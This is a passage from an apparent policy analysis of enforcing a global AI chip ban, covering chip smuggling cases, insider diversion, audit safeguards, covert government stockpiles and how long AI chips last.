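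Even if every owner were honest, it would be hard to get the figure down to 0.1 percent, because chips break. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. The average chip in today's stock is about a year old, so at that rate roughly 0.5 percent of the stock, or 250,000 H100e, would already have failed. Some owners will have returned those chips to the manufacturer, but others will have thrown them away without keeping good records. Under the MIRI agreement, these would still count as working chips. Most would be harmless, but inspectors would struggle to tell them from chips that someone had sold.

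### Chips that smugglers have already moved

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which is 0.6 to 3.2 percent of today's stock. Smugglers have moved more since then, so perhaps 1 percent of the world's chips would already be away from their recorded owners before anyone reacted to a ban.

Smuggled chips appear in Nvidia's sales figures, but the sales records don't show where they ended up. For example, the records might name a company in Malaysia that received 1,000 servers and no longer exists. Epoch AI counts chips when the manufacturer records the revenue, so its world total should include smuggled chips, although its figure for China excludes them.

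Sales records can still show how many chips are missing, but not where they are. Comparing Megaspeed's imports with the chips at its sites, for example, revealed the gap of 50,000. If inspectors found an H100 in a server room in Shenzhen, they could also use its serial number to look up its first buyer.

If China's government joined a ban and acted quickly, it could find many more smuggled chips than American investigators have. The trade is fairly open inside China, so the government could trace many of the chips through ordinary business and customs records. A long public negotiation would give holders time to move their chips and destroy those records.

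## Could insiders keep taking chips out of custody?

Even if inspectors found every chip, they would have to trust other people to look after the chips. Insider diversion happens when people with authorised access to chips, orders or records help move chips to forbidden buyers. Prosecutors in New York and Taiwan brought two large cases of this kind in 2026, both alleging that insiders obtained chips by lying about a sale. A full ban would end such sales, but guards, technicians and scrapping contractors would still have access to millions of existing chips.

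### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send Supermicro servers to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. They and the executives prepared false records so that Supermicro would approve the orders. Supermicro sent the servers to its Taiwan facilities and then on to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

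The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for Supermicro's auditors, including in August 2025. They reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors say a company auditor who should have been at a separate inspection was off site, "entertaining himself".

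The widely reported $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors valued only part of what reached China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers the defendants had the company order went to China.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027, and Chang has yet to appear in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the trial of Liaw, who denies the charges, has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Sun's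 plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but no court has yet decided how many servers reached China or whether Liaw took part.

Supermicro is not a defendant. It says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme, and it dismissed several employees after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said the company's compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. Supermicro did audit the buyer, but if the allegations are true, the auditors wrongly accepted boxes and labels as proof that working servers were inside.

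### The Keelung case

In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery over smuggled B300 chips, and a ninth in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. Only one of the nine worked for Nvidia, although China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) describes them all as Nvidia employees.

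Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the defendants' jobs:

| Employer | Defendant's job |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Taiwan office | Distribution manager, surnamed Chang |
| Supermicro's Taiwan branch | Two sales managers |
| Albatron, a Supermicro distributor | Chief executive |
| Chief Telecom, a data-centre company | Project manager |
| Chance See, a customs-clearance firm | Head of the company |
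| Long Wins, a trading company | Head of the company |
| Flying Tiger, a server seller | President |
| Quintai Electronics | Head of the company, charged only in the related case |

The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls the indictment the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. The person in charge of Flying Tiger is still at large.

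Nvidia and Supermicro had stricter rules than many sellers. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document who would use the servers and agree not to resell them. For any order of more than eight servers, staff from both companies had to inspect the site. Flying Tiger was on the whitelist, though prosecutors have not disclosed how it got there. It ordered 130 servers and said it would install them at Chief Telecom. The defendants allegedly knew that Chief Telecom had too little electricity and bandwidth for that many. Chang still told Nvidia that the required verification was complete, and Supermicro agreed to the sale.

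Seventy-four of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56 after noticing irregularities in the paperwork. At eight chips per server, about 600 chips got through, less than 1 percent of the number Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro case. Prosecutors say the fugitive from Flying Tiger received more than $21.2 million, or almost $290,000 per server that reached China.

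Prosecutors are seeking five-year sentences for four of the defendants, including Chang, whom they call the "key figure" in releasing the chips, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these accusations.

It isn't clear that the companies' checks exposed the scheme. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. But the Taiwanese outlet SETN reports in *意外抓到內鬼！* that the case began with a drug investigation. Both accounts could be true if Supermicro began cooperating after investigators had found evidence of the scheme.

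### Gaps in Nvidia's checks

*NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, October 2026) says that US officials had reportedly highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling. If the Keelung charges are true, one such gap is that Nvidia relied on a manager's word that someone had inspected the site. That manager worked in distribution, so his job was partly to get chips to customers.

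According to Patel, Nvidia has repeatedly said it can't see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. That is true of many small sales, but Nvidia was able to count the chips at Megaspeed's sites. It could probably do the same for other large customers, but not for a smaller buyer that resold its servers within days.

### Who would look after the chips under a ban?

Under a full ban, someone would still have custody of the existing chips. If data centres kept running, that would mostly be the people who already work there. If governments removed the chips, as Krueger proposes, many more people would handle them, including drivers, warehouse staff, inspectors and scrapping contractors.

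| Custodian | How a chip could go missing | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | The technician reports a working chip as broken and takes it | The chip stays on the register until an inspector has examined it |
| Warehouse worker | The worker swaps a server for a replica | Outside auditors switch on a random selection |
| Driver | Fewer servers arrive than left | Different people count and seal the load at each end |
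| Scrapping contractor | The contractor certifies destruction but keeps the chip | Inspectors identify the chip and watch its destruction |
| Inspector | The inspector signs for a count that never happened | A second team repeats some counts without warning |
| Official | The official approves a false transfer or alters the register | Other countries keep their own copies of the register |

Owners have a good reason to protect chips that earn money. If a cloud company's chip disappears, the company loses rental income, and its software shows within minutes that the chip is offline. Chips awaiting destruction earn nothing, and if the government has already paid for them, their former owner has no financial reason to care where they go.

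### How records and holdings come apart

Custodians can check a store with simple bookkeeping:

**missing chips = last count + arrivals − recorded departures − present count**

Nuclear inspectors use a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium. Their measurements always contain some error because plants handle these materials as powders and liquids. Chips are easier to account for because each is a separate object with a serial number, and many also contain a secret key that inspectors can test. If the records list 10,000 chips and inspectors count 9,992, eight are missing.

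An audit can miss stolen chips if its numbers are wrong. If the first count left out 100 chips, someone could later remove 100 without the audit showing a shortage. Someone could also record stolen chips as scrapped or sent to another site. Replicas, or chips borrowed from a neighbouring store for the day of the audit, could inflate the present count. Honest mistakes matter too, because if a store's records are always slightly wrong, a thief can blame missing chips on another error.

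Auditors can prevent stores from borrowing chips to pass a count by checking neighbouring stores on the same day. They can expose replicas by testing keys, but they can't test a broken chip this way. A thief could therefore replace a working chip with a dead one and claim that the original had failed. Hundreds of thousands of dead chips probably exist already, so inspectors would need to record each chip's physical markings while it still worked and compare them with those of any chip later reported as failed.

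### How well would the safeguards work?

Under a two-person rule, nobody may handle chips or approve their release alone. Suppose one worker in a hundred would take a bribe. If managers pair workers at random, only about one pair in 10,000 would contain two such workers. This protection mostly disappears if a corrupt worker can choose a partner, so managers would have to change the pairs often and without notice.

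The Keelung case suggests that this safeguard can fail. Staff at both Nvidia and Supermicro had to inspect large orders, yet prosecutors charged people at both companies. The eight people accused over the exports came from seven employers. Splitting responsibility between companies does little good if everyone involved expects a share of the profit. An inspector who works for another government and gains nothing from the sale would be harder to recruit into such a scheme, though not impossible.

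Serial-number audits work best when outsiders choose the date and which chips to check. The defendants in the Supermicro case had time to prepare their replicas, and an auditor would have learned nothing useful from checking the stickers. Cameras recorded the preparations, so an independent team watching the footage live might have discovered them before the inspection.

To witness a chip's destruction, inspectors should first test its key, then keep the chip in sight until a machine has crushed both the processor and its memory, and only then remove it from the register. If they see only the fragments, they can't tell whether those came from working chips, broken ones or replicas.

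### How much could insiders take?

In the Supermicro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks. At Epoch AI's average of about $31,000 per chip for that case, those servers would have held around 16,000 chips. The scheme could continue because Supermicro kept making servers and the front company kept ordering them.

Theft from a closed store has a lower limit:

**largest loss before discovery = chips taken per week × weeks until the next reliable count**

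Insiders also can't take more chips than a warehouse holds. Suppose a warehouse holds 20,000 chips and a corrupt crew removes five eight-chip servers a week. If audits happen every three months, the crew could take about 520 chips between them. An audit of 300 randomly chosen chips would then almost certainly find at least one missing. To match those few weeks of the Supermicro scheme, crews at about 30 warehouses would each have to take 520 chips.

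A crew that didn't mind being discovered could take more at once. With one server per pallet, emptying the warehouse would take roughly 100 lorries, which guards would be unlikely to miss. But a single lorry could carry about 26 servers, or 208 chips, worth more than $10 million at the $50,000 per chip that William's customer agreed to pay in 2024.

Insiders would have to steal about 1 percent of the world's AI chips each year to replace all of today's black-market trade, based on Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. At a large site, an audit of 300 chips would usually reveal a 1 percent loss. Small owners are a greater worry because they are less likely to have guards, good records or regular audits.

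Destroying the chips would increase the risk of theft at first and reduce it later. If the average chip is equivalent to two H100s, the world has about 25 million chips. Destroying them all in two years would mean processing about 34,000 a day. If one in a thousand went missing on the way, thieves would get 25,000 chips. If governments instead left the chips in place and one in a thousand disappeared each year, thieves would get almost 250,000 over ten years, or somewhat fewer once breakdowns shrank the stock. If stored chips did disappear at that rate, destroying them would be safer unless it was done extremely carelessly.

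It is unclear whether insiders would keep taking chips, because there is very little public evidence on theft from data centres. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases doesn't describe any in which staff stole chips from a data centre against its owner's wishes. The Megaspeed case comes closest, but the suspicion there is that the company itself moved the chips. Such thefts may be rare, or companies may keep them quiet to avoid alarming customers and insurers.

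A low rate of insider theft today would also be weak evidence about theft under a ban, since smugglers can still get thousands of new chips with false paperwork and have no need to bribe a technician to steal eight. Once that supply ended, a technician could earn roughly a year's pay by stealing one or two chips. The first audits under a ban would probably provide the first useful figures on how many people accept such bribes.

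## Could a government hide or acquire chips in spite of the ban?

A technician who steals chips has to hide them from the police and inspectors, but a government controls its own police and decides what to tell foreign inspectors. A government could therefore keep some chips for a secret AI programme even if the black market had disappeared.

Chinese universities and military units already seek restricted American chips, but the recorded purchases are small. The number of chips China could keep out of an international agreement is much less certain. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

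### What can a government do that a smuggler can't?

Smugglers stop when the risk of prison is too great for the profit. A government can protect its buyers from prosecution and doesn't need to resell the chips. At the $50,000 per H100 that William's customer agreed to pay, 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion. A large country could afford several times that for a programme it thought vital to its security.

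Inspections would start from what each government declared after searching its own territory. Inspectors could compare the declaration with manufacturers' sales records, but those records would list many smuggled chips under Malaysia or Singapore rather than the country where they ended up. The records for Chinese-made chips would come from companies that Beijing can give orders to.

Inspectors would also lack a reliable total to start from. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the question in its title remains unanswered. It tries to answer it in two ways, by counting every chip that China could have obtained and by working out how many its AI models must need. Two such estimates could easily differ by 10 percent even if China had hidden nothing.

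Governments would also have time to prepare. Because they would negotiate the ban, they would know it was coming before most chip owners did, and they could legally buy and store chips until it took effect. American export controls make this harder for China, but it could still set aside Chinese chips or some of the H200s that Washington now lets it buy.

But governments have weaknesses that smugglers lack. Foreign intelligence services watch governments far more closely than they watch server dealers. A secret AI programme also needs researchers, engineers and officials, any of whom might reveal it. If one did, the country could face sanctions or an attack.

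### How many restricted chips do Chinese state bodies buy?

Some purchases appear in public records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. Companies without proper credentials supplied the chips as part of contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. In November 2026, Yang also reported on records of blacklisted Chinese universities obtaining Nvidia chips.

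The Chinese military openly asks for American chips too. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, analysed thousands of its AI-related procurement documents and found hundreds from 2023 to 2026 that requested advanced American-designed AI hardware. Only some of that hardware was under export control.

In May 2025, a military laboratory requested 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. That is few enough to stay undeclared under the MIRI agreement. Another request, two months later, was for a server with H20s to run simulations. Military units sometimes try to rent chips instead. In July 2024, one sought 10 million hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

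The requests are good evidence that some Chinese military units want American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the military "simply can't rely" on them. The requests don't prove that anyone delivered the chips, and many of the documents also require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick accept that their data can't show how widely the military uses American chips.

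Kondi's count of 56 chips is tiny compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Kondi believes the true number is almost certainly larger than the count, which covers only about six months and only chips that the records name. A secret programme is unlikely to publish its orders, so public records are a poor guide to how many chips it could get. But they suggest that ordinary state institutions can buy restricted chips without trying hard to hide it.

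### Does Beijing direct the trade or tolerate it?

If Beijing has mostly tolerated chip smuggling, meaning it knew about the trade and let it continue, it could end much of the trade by joining a ban and enforcing it. If its officials have directed the smuggling by arranging, ordering or paying for shipments, they would already have the contacts and front companies to build up a secret stock of chips after Beijing signed.

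There is plenty of evidence that Beijing tolerates the trade. Dealers advertise openly, and Chinese customs appears to record many smuggled servers as ordinary imports. Purchases by universities and military units are also consistent with toleration, since a laboratory may buy restricted chips for its own needs without instructions from the central government.

The evidence that the Chinese government directs chip smuggling is newer and less certain. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has worked for at least two years to overcome Western export restrictions. The ministry reportedly has a working group that gathers intelligence on the chip industry and helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYT* (2026), a Turkish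 account of the same reporting, adds that the group answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin.

The Times attributes this to current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. If they are right, the Chinese state has done much more than tolerate smuggling. However, helping companies to smuggle chips differs from collecting chips for a secret state programme, and it is unclear how many chips the group helped to bring in.

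The Times also reported that about $3.6 billion of Chinese government money had flowed through companies linked to the family or business associates of Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. The Hitavada says the money funded technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips. The research did not establish whether the Chinese military had used those data centres. Kondi's findings on Megaspeed are also tentative. The company's ownership is opaque, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

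American officials allege that Alice Huang worked with Chinese intelligence to spy on Jensen Huang. China calls the allegation "pure fabrication". Jensen Huang said in remarks prepared for Congress that he did not believe she was a spy, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Even if the allegation were true, it would not show that the ministry directed Megaspeed's shipments.

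Beijing's import restrictions complicate the case that it directs the smuggling. It kept out the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow them, which it would not have done if it simply wanted as many American chips as possible. Perhaps Beijing wants to reserve most of the market for Chinese chipmakers while getting American chips for a few favoured users. Different parts of the government may also want different things.

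### How many chips could China set aside?

In a supplement to *AI 2040* on covert AI projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by the start of a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The Project assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, while the United States competently carries out the policies in Plan A. It sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside this range.

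The table below converts these shares into numbers of chips. The percentages for the median and the scenario branch are based on a world total of 200 million H100e, which *AI 2040* assumes for the start of 2029. The last column applies the same shares to today's stock.

| | Share of world capacity | H100e in early 2029 | H100e at today's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.1 percent | 200,000 | 50,000 |
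| One branch of the scenario | 0.25 percent | 500,000 | 125,000 |
| Median | 0.75 percent | 1.5 million | 375,000 |
| High end | 1.4 percent | 2.8 million | 700,000 |

The median does not allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In the branch with about 500,000 H100e, the secret project makes slow progress because it lacks computing power. The scenario assumes that about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, so lawful developers would have about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project.

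If China still held about a tenth of the world's capacity in 2029, it would have around 20 million H100e. To reach the median entirely from that stock, it would have to hide about one chip in 13, and to reach the high end, one in seven. This would be difficult if inspectors had good records of China's chips, but they would probably have good records for only some of them.

The smuggling record suggests that the estimate for a secret project depends heavily on how well America enforces its chip controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved about 3 percent of the world's capacity into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the high end of 1.4 percent for a secret project. The two figures are not directly comparable, because smugglers had more than three years and sold to many buyers who made little effort to hide. A secret project would have to gather its chips under one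 organisation and keep them hidden from inspectors. But if American enforcement before a deal were no better than it has been so far, 1.4 percent could be too low a limit.

The estimate also depends on the one-year head start. Negotiations over a worldwide ban could easily last longer than a year, and a suspicious government might begin hoarding before they started. But the estimate also allows China to keep chips that the United States strongly suspects it has, as long as the evidence remains ambiguous. If inspectors could act on strong suspicion, China could keep fewer chips.

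Members of the team behind the estimate had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they remain substantially uncertain. They think further research could improve the analysis a good deal. In their scenario, the world becomes very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of better lie detectors and new ways to verify how people use AI. They think others would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e even without those inventions, but they are less sure of this.

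The estimated share is for Plan A, where factories keep making chips after the deal. Under a full ban, a government could not divert newly made legal chips to enlarge its hidden stock or replace chips that failed. Before the ban began, it would have to hide nearly all the chips it would need, unless it could buy from the black market or run a secret fab.

The estimate covers only China, but the United States would find it easier to hide chips. About 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 is in the United States, so an American agency would not have to smuggle any chips in. If it hid 0.5 percent of the chips there today, it would have the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s. China would therefore have good reason to demand inspections in the United States as strict as those it accepted itself.

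### Would frightened governments cheat?

In the July 2026 discussion of the AI Futures Project post, the commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain was not very worried about secret projects. They argued that if the United States and China had the political will to do that, both would be afraid of AI, so neither would want to build it in secret. The commenter also couldn't see who else could run a project with 100,000 hidden chips.

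Another participant replied that "the game theory doesn't work out this way", because each country could gain power over the other by building an AI somewhat more powerful than would be best for the world. If both thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by secretly going a little beyond it.

A simple model shows what each side's argument needs. Suppose that others discover a secret project with probability *d* and then impose a cost *P* on the country. If nobody discovers it, the country gains an advantage worth *G*, but it also runs a risk *r* of a catastrophe that would cost it *L*. Cheating pays if:

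**(1 − d) × (G − r × L) > d × P**

If a government's fear makes *r × L* larger than *G*, it would not cheat even if nobody could catch it, and the case for dismantling relies on this. The reply is that a government can choose how far to go. A small violation might add only a little risk, and the country that commits it would bear only part of the harm while keeping the whole advantage.

The reply is persuasive if danger increases gradually with an AI's power. It is weaker if officials don't know where the danger begins, because even a small violation could then cause a catastrophe. A small violation may also bring only a small advantage, which a moderate chance of punishment could outweigh. Only a large violation would be worth hiding 100,000 chips for, and fear should deter large violations most.

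A participant in the discussion considered what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both had an efficient method for building superintelligence and could each use it in secret. To hold back, each would have to be much more convinced of the danger than it needed to be to join a deal. A government can support a deal because it fears losing a race, and still build the AI if it thinks it can win secretly.

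The commenter who favoured dismantling answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour, even when cheating would benefit them. The other participant agreed but said this was a different argument. Fear determines what limit countries want, and honour and transparency help determine whether they keep to it.

Publicly dismantling its fabs would be some evidence that a government was sincere, because the country would lose a great deal. However, a government with a hidden stock of chips would lose less, and its chips would become more valuable as everyone else's disappeared. China would also give up less than the American-led side, because it has no EUV machines to destroy. Even if the officials who signed the ban sincerely feared AI, their successors ten years later might not.

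Few other governments could hide 100,000 chips. All countries outside the United States and China together have the equivalent of roughly 9 million H100s today, so a single project would need more than 1 percent of that. A rich country with many data centres might manage to hide that many, but it would be more vulnerable to pressure from the US and Chinese governments.

### Would anyone discover a project and attack it?

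The same commenter guessed that spies had a better than 70 percent chance of discovering a covert project, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. A 70 percent chance of discovery over ten years works out to about 11 percent a year, which seems plausible for a large project with many staff. However, a project that survives its first few years is probably one of the better hidden, so its chance of discovery may fall over time. A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network also lasted for many years before governments broke it up.

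If the chance of discovery were 70 percent, cheating would be worthwhile only if the advantage, minus the risk of catastrophe, were more than 2.3 times as large as the punishment. The punishment could be very severe, such as an attack that destroyed the project and led to a wider war. A leader who expected only a diplomatic protest would be much less worried.

Some people in Washington already discuss attacks of this kind. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report in which a former Obama-era national security adviser calls on the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. Plan A would deliberately create "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries could wreck one another's data centres.

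A threat to bomb a data centre is more credible if its location is known. Before bombing a site in a country with nuclear weapons, leaders would want to be confident that the chips were there, and the AI Futures Project's estimate is about chips that China could acquire without giving them that confidence. They would also fear retaliation. Attacking a small country would be less dangerous, so the threat would deter small countries more than the two countries that could most easily hide chips.

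### Is a hidden stock worth more after a ban?

A commenter who appears to be one of Plan A's creators thought 100,000 hidden chips might matter a great deal in a world without a chip industry. Under Plan A, they would give a country little advantage because everyone else would have so many more. The commenter imagined a scenario in which negotiations over restarting AI development were still going on in 2040, while a secret project had found methods 10 to 100 times more efficient than those of 2030 and was a few years from automating AI research.

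The table shows how much a ban could change the value of 500,000 hidden H100e, the number in the *AI 2040* branch. The tenfold growth and the 99 percent collection rate are only examples.

| Regime | H100e in other hands | For each hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, early 2029 | About 200 million | 400 |
| Plan A, after tenfold growth | About 2 billion | 4,000 |
| Full ban, data centres keep running | About 200 million, fewer as chips fail | 400 at first; fewer later if the hidden chips stay in storage |
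| Full ban, governments remove 99 percent of all chips | About 1.5 million, in scattered lots | 3 |

Under the strictest ban, the secret project could own the largest collection of AI chips in the world, and it would have longer to use its advantage. Under Plan A, the other countries could respond to cheating by using their own, much larger stock of chips for the same purpose, perhaps within weeks. If they had destroyed their chips and fabs, they might need ten years to rebuild, so they would have to rely more on sanctions and military threats.

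But the commenter who favoured dismantling argued that a secretly built AI would have fewer resources to use in a world without large data centres or many robots. To gain military power, it would have to direct the building of factories and drones, which other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, it could plan the capture of a few percent of the lawful data centres and link up with an existing robot economy. The commenter made an exception for an AI powerful enough to build unbeatable weapons in a basement.

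A ban that stopped most AI research as well as chip production would also deprive a secret project of lawful developers' discoveries, forcing it to rely on its own scientists. Plan A, by contrast, makes all AI research public, so a secret project could use each new discovery without paying for it. If the ban covered only hardware, other researchers might keep publishing more efficient methods, which would make the hidden chips more useful every year.

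The commenter who worried about hidden chips admitted that it wasn't obvious which plan was better. A full ban probably makes a successful secret project less likely but more dangerous. Governments could reduce that danger by keeping some chips under joint guard, instead of destroying them all, to respond more quickly to a cheat. They would then need to protect the reserve from thieves and from any member that wanted to seize it.

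## What could the leftover chips do, and for how long?

Under a full ban, a secret project couldn't replace its chips when they failed. In the July 2026 discussion of *AI 2040*, the commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain thought that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. If so, inspectors would only have to enforce the ban until the hidden chips failed. The failure records suggest that most chips last longer than that, at least where someone can repair them, and better algorithms could make the working chips more useful every year.

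### Do most AI chips break within five years?

A stock that loses half its chips in five years is losing about 13 percent a year. Tom's Hardware popularised a claim of even faster losses, with data-centre chips lasting one to three years. It attributed the claim to an Alphabet engineer whose name it could not verify. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the quotation to an anonymous investor's post. He suspects it began in a paid interview service, where insiders have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

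Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 H100s has better data. Unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days. Meta blamed 148 of these on faulty GPUs (the type of processor that Nvidia sells as AI chips) and 72 on the GPUs' memory. Together, those two causes account for about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that Meta was counting stopped jobs, not replaced chips, though people often quote the figure as a 9 percent failure rate.

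One error can stop a whole job because the chips have to exchange results after every training step. Engineers then restart the job from the last saved copy, often with the same chip. An H100 with a faulty row of memory cells, for example, can switch to a spare row after a reset. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 1,056 A100s and H100s in Delta, an American supercomputer, and found that such mechanisms handled 92 percent of the H100s' uncorrectable memory errors. In one case, recovery took 19 hours.

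Jobs on very large clusters would keep stopping even if no chip ever failed, because network links can fail too. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. A link failure would probably stop a job within half an hour of its start.

Newer chips show the same pattern. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days in a cluster of 504 B200s that was training a South Korean language model. Ten of them came with an error code from the GPU's driver, a rate of 13 such failures a year per hundred chips. But for all ten, Nvidia's standard response to the code is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Some of the hardware probably had worse problems than those fixes suggest, since three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from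 a job.

Operators seem to replace far fewer chips than these counts imply. Delta's overall rate, the 0.45 percent a year that IAPS cites, comes from six replacements. Zeoli breaks it down into 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s. At the H100 rate, 96 percent of a stock would still work after five years. But the sample is small, the H100 data cover less than five months, and those chips were busy only 41 percent of the time. Zeoli also cites Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 older V100s at more than 80 percent utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4 percent of them had a double-bit memory error, though chips can fail in other ways.

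Titan, an earlier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, gives the commenter more support. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 of its older GPUs, of which 4,220 (22 percent) failed, many at around three and a half years. Titan held about 19,000 GPUs at a time but used more than 30,000 over nearly seven years, so the laboratory must have installed more than 10,000 replacements, perhaps many as a precaution. ORNL's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes an unexpected wave of failures that began in 2016 to corrosion of a circuit-board resistor, which a good workshop could replace.

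The most worrying figure for a secret project comes from IBM, which reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many failures needed repair by the vendor. The rate probably covers more than the chips, but a secret project couldn't send any hardware back to the manufacturer. At 2 percent a month with no repairs, 22 percent of the hardware would be out of action within a year.

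Cloud companies keep some chips for much longer than five years. Google withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. These examples show that old chips can still be worth running, but they don't show how many failed over those years.

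Most AI chips therefore probably survive five years of use if someone can repair the boards around them. Without repairs, the commenter's estimate could be about right.

### Worn out, outdated or written off?

Much of the public argument over how long AI chips last is about accounting. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over a four-year life, or $5,000 a year over eight years. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry think large technology companies overstate their profits by assuming chips last longer than they do. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports one investment manager's view that the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years.

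These numbers are a poor guide to when a chip will stop working. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to the National Law Review. The durability of the two companies' machines is unlikely to have changed in opposite directions at the same time.

A chip can also become obsolete while it still works. Epoch AI found that, for five chip designs since the V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when published. One reason to replace working chips is that a data centre with a limited power supply can earn more by giving that power to newer chips, which do more work per watt (Princeton CITP, *AI Chip Lifespans*, 2025).

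Under a full ban, owners would have no newer chips to use the power for, so they would keep running old ones for as long as the work was worth more than the electricity and upkeep. Zeoli puts the cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, while customers pay $1.02 to $1.58 an hour to rent one, six years after its launch. Better software can also make an old chip faster. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say it can raise an A100's performance to two or three times its original level.

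### Who repairs chips that Nvidia won't?

China already has a repair trade for chips that Nvidia can't legally service there. Reuters found about a dozen firms doing this work in July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One firm in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, a small fraction of the price of a new one. Another firm said it could repair 200 a month. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs a repair. Figures like this may have led to the belief that chips fail after five years.

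Repair workshops fix fans and circuit boards, diagnose memory faults and replace broken parts. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent shops that take working silicon from dead boards and rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's official versions. Its reporters met one repairer who thought it was no big deal to unsolder a GPU and give it new solder balls so it could go on another board.

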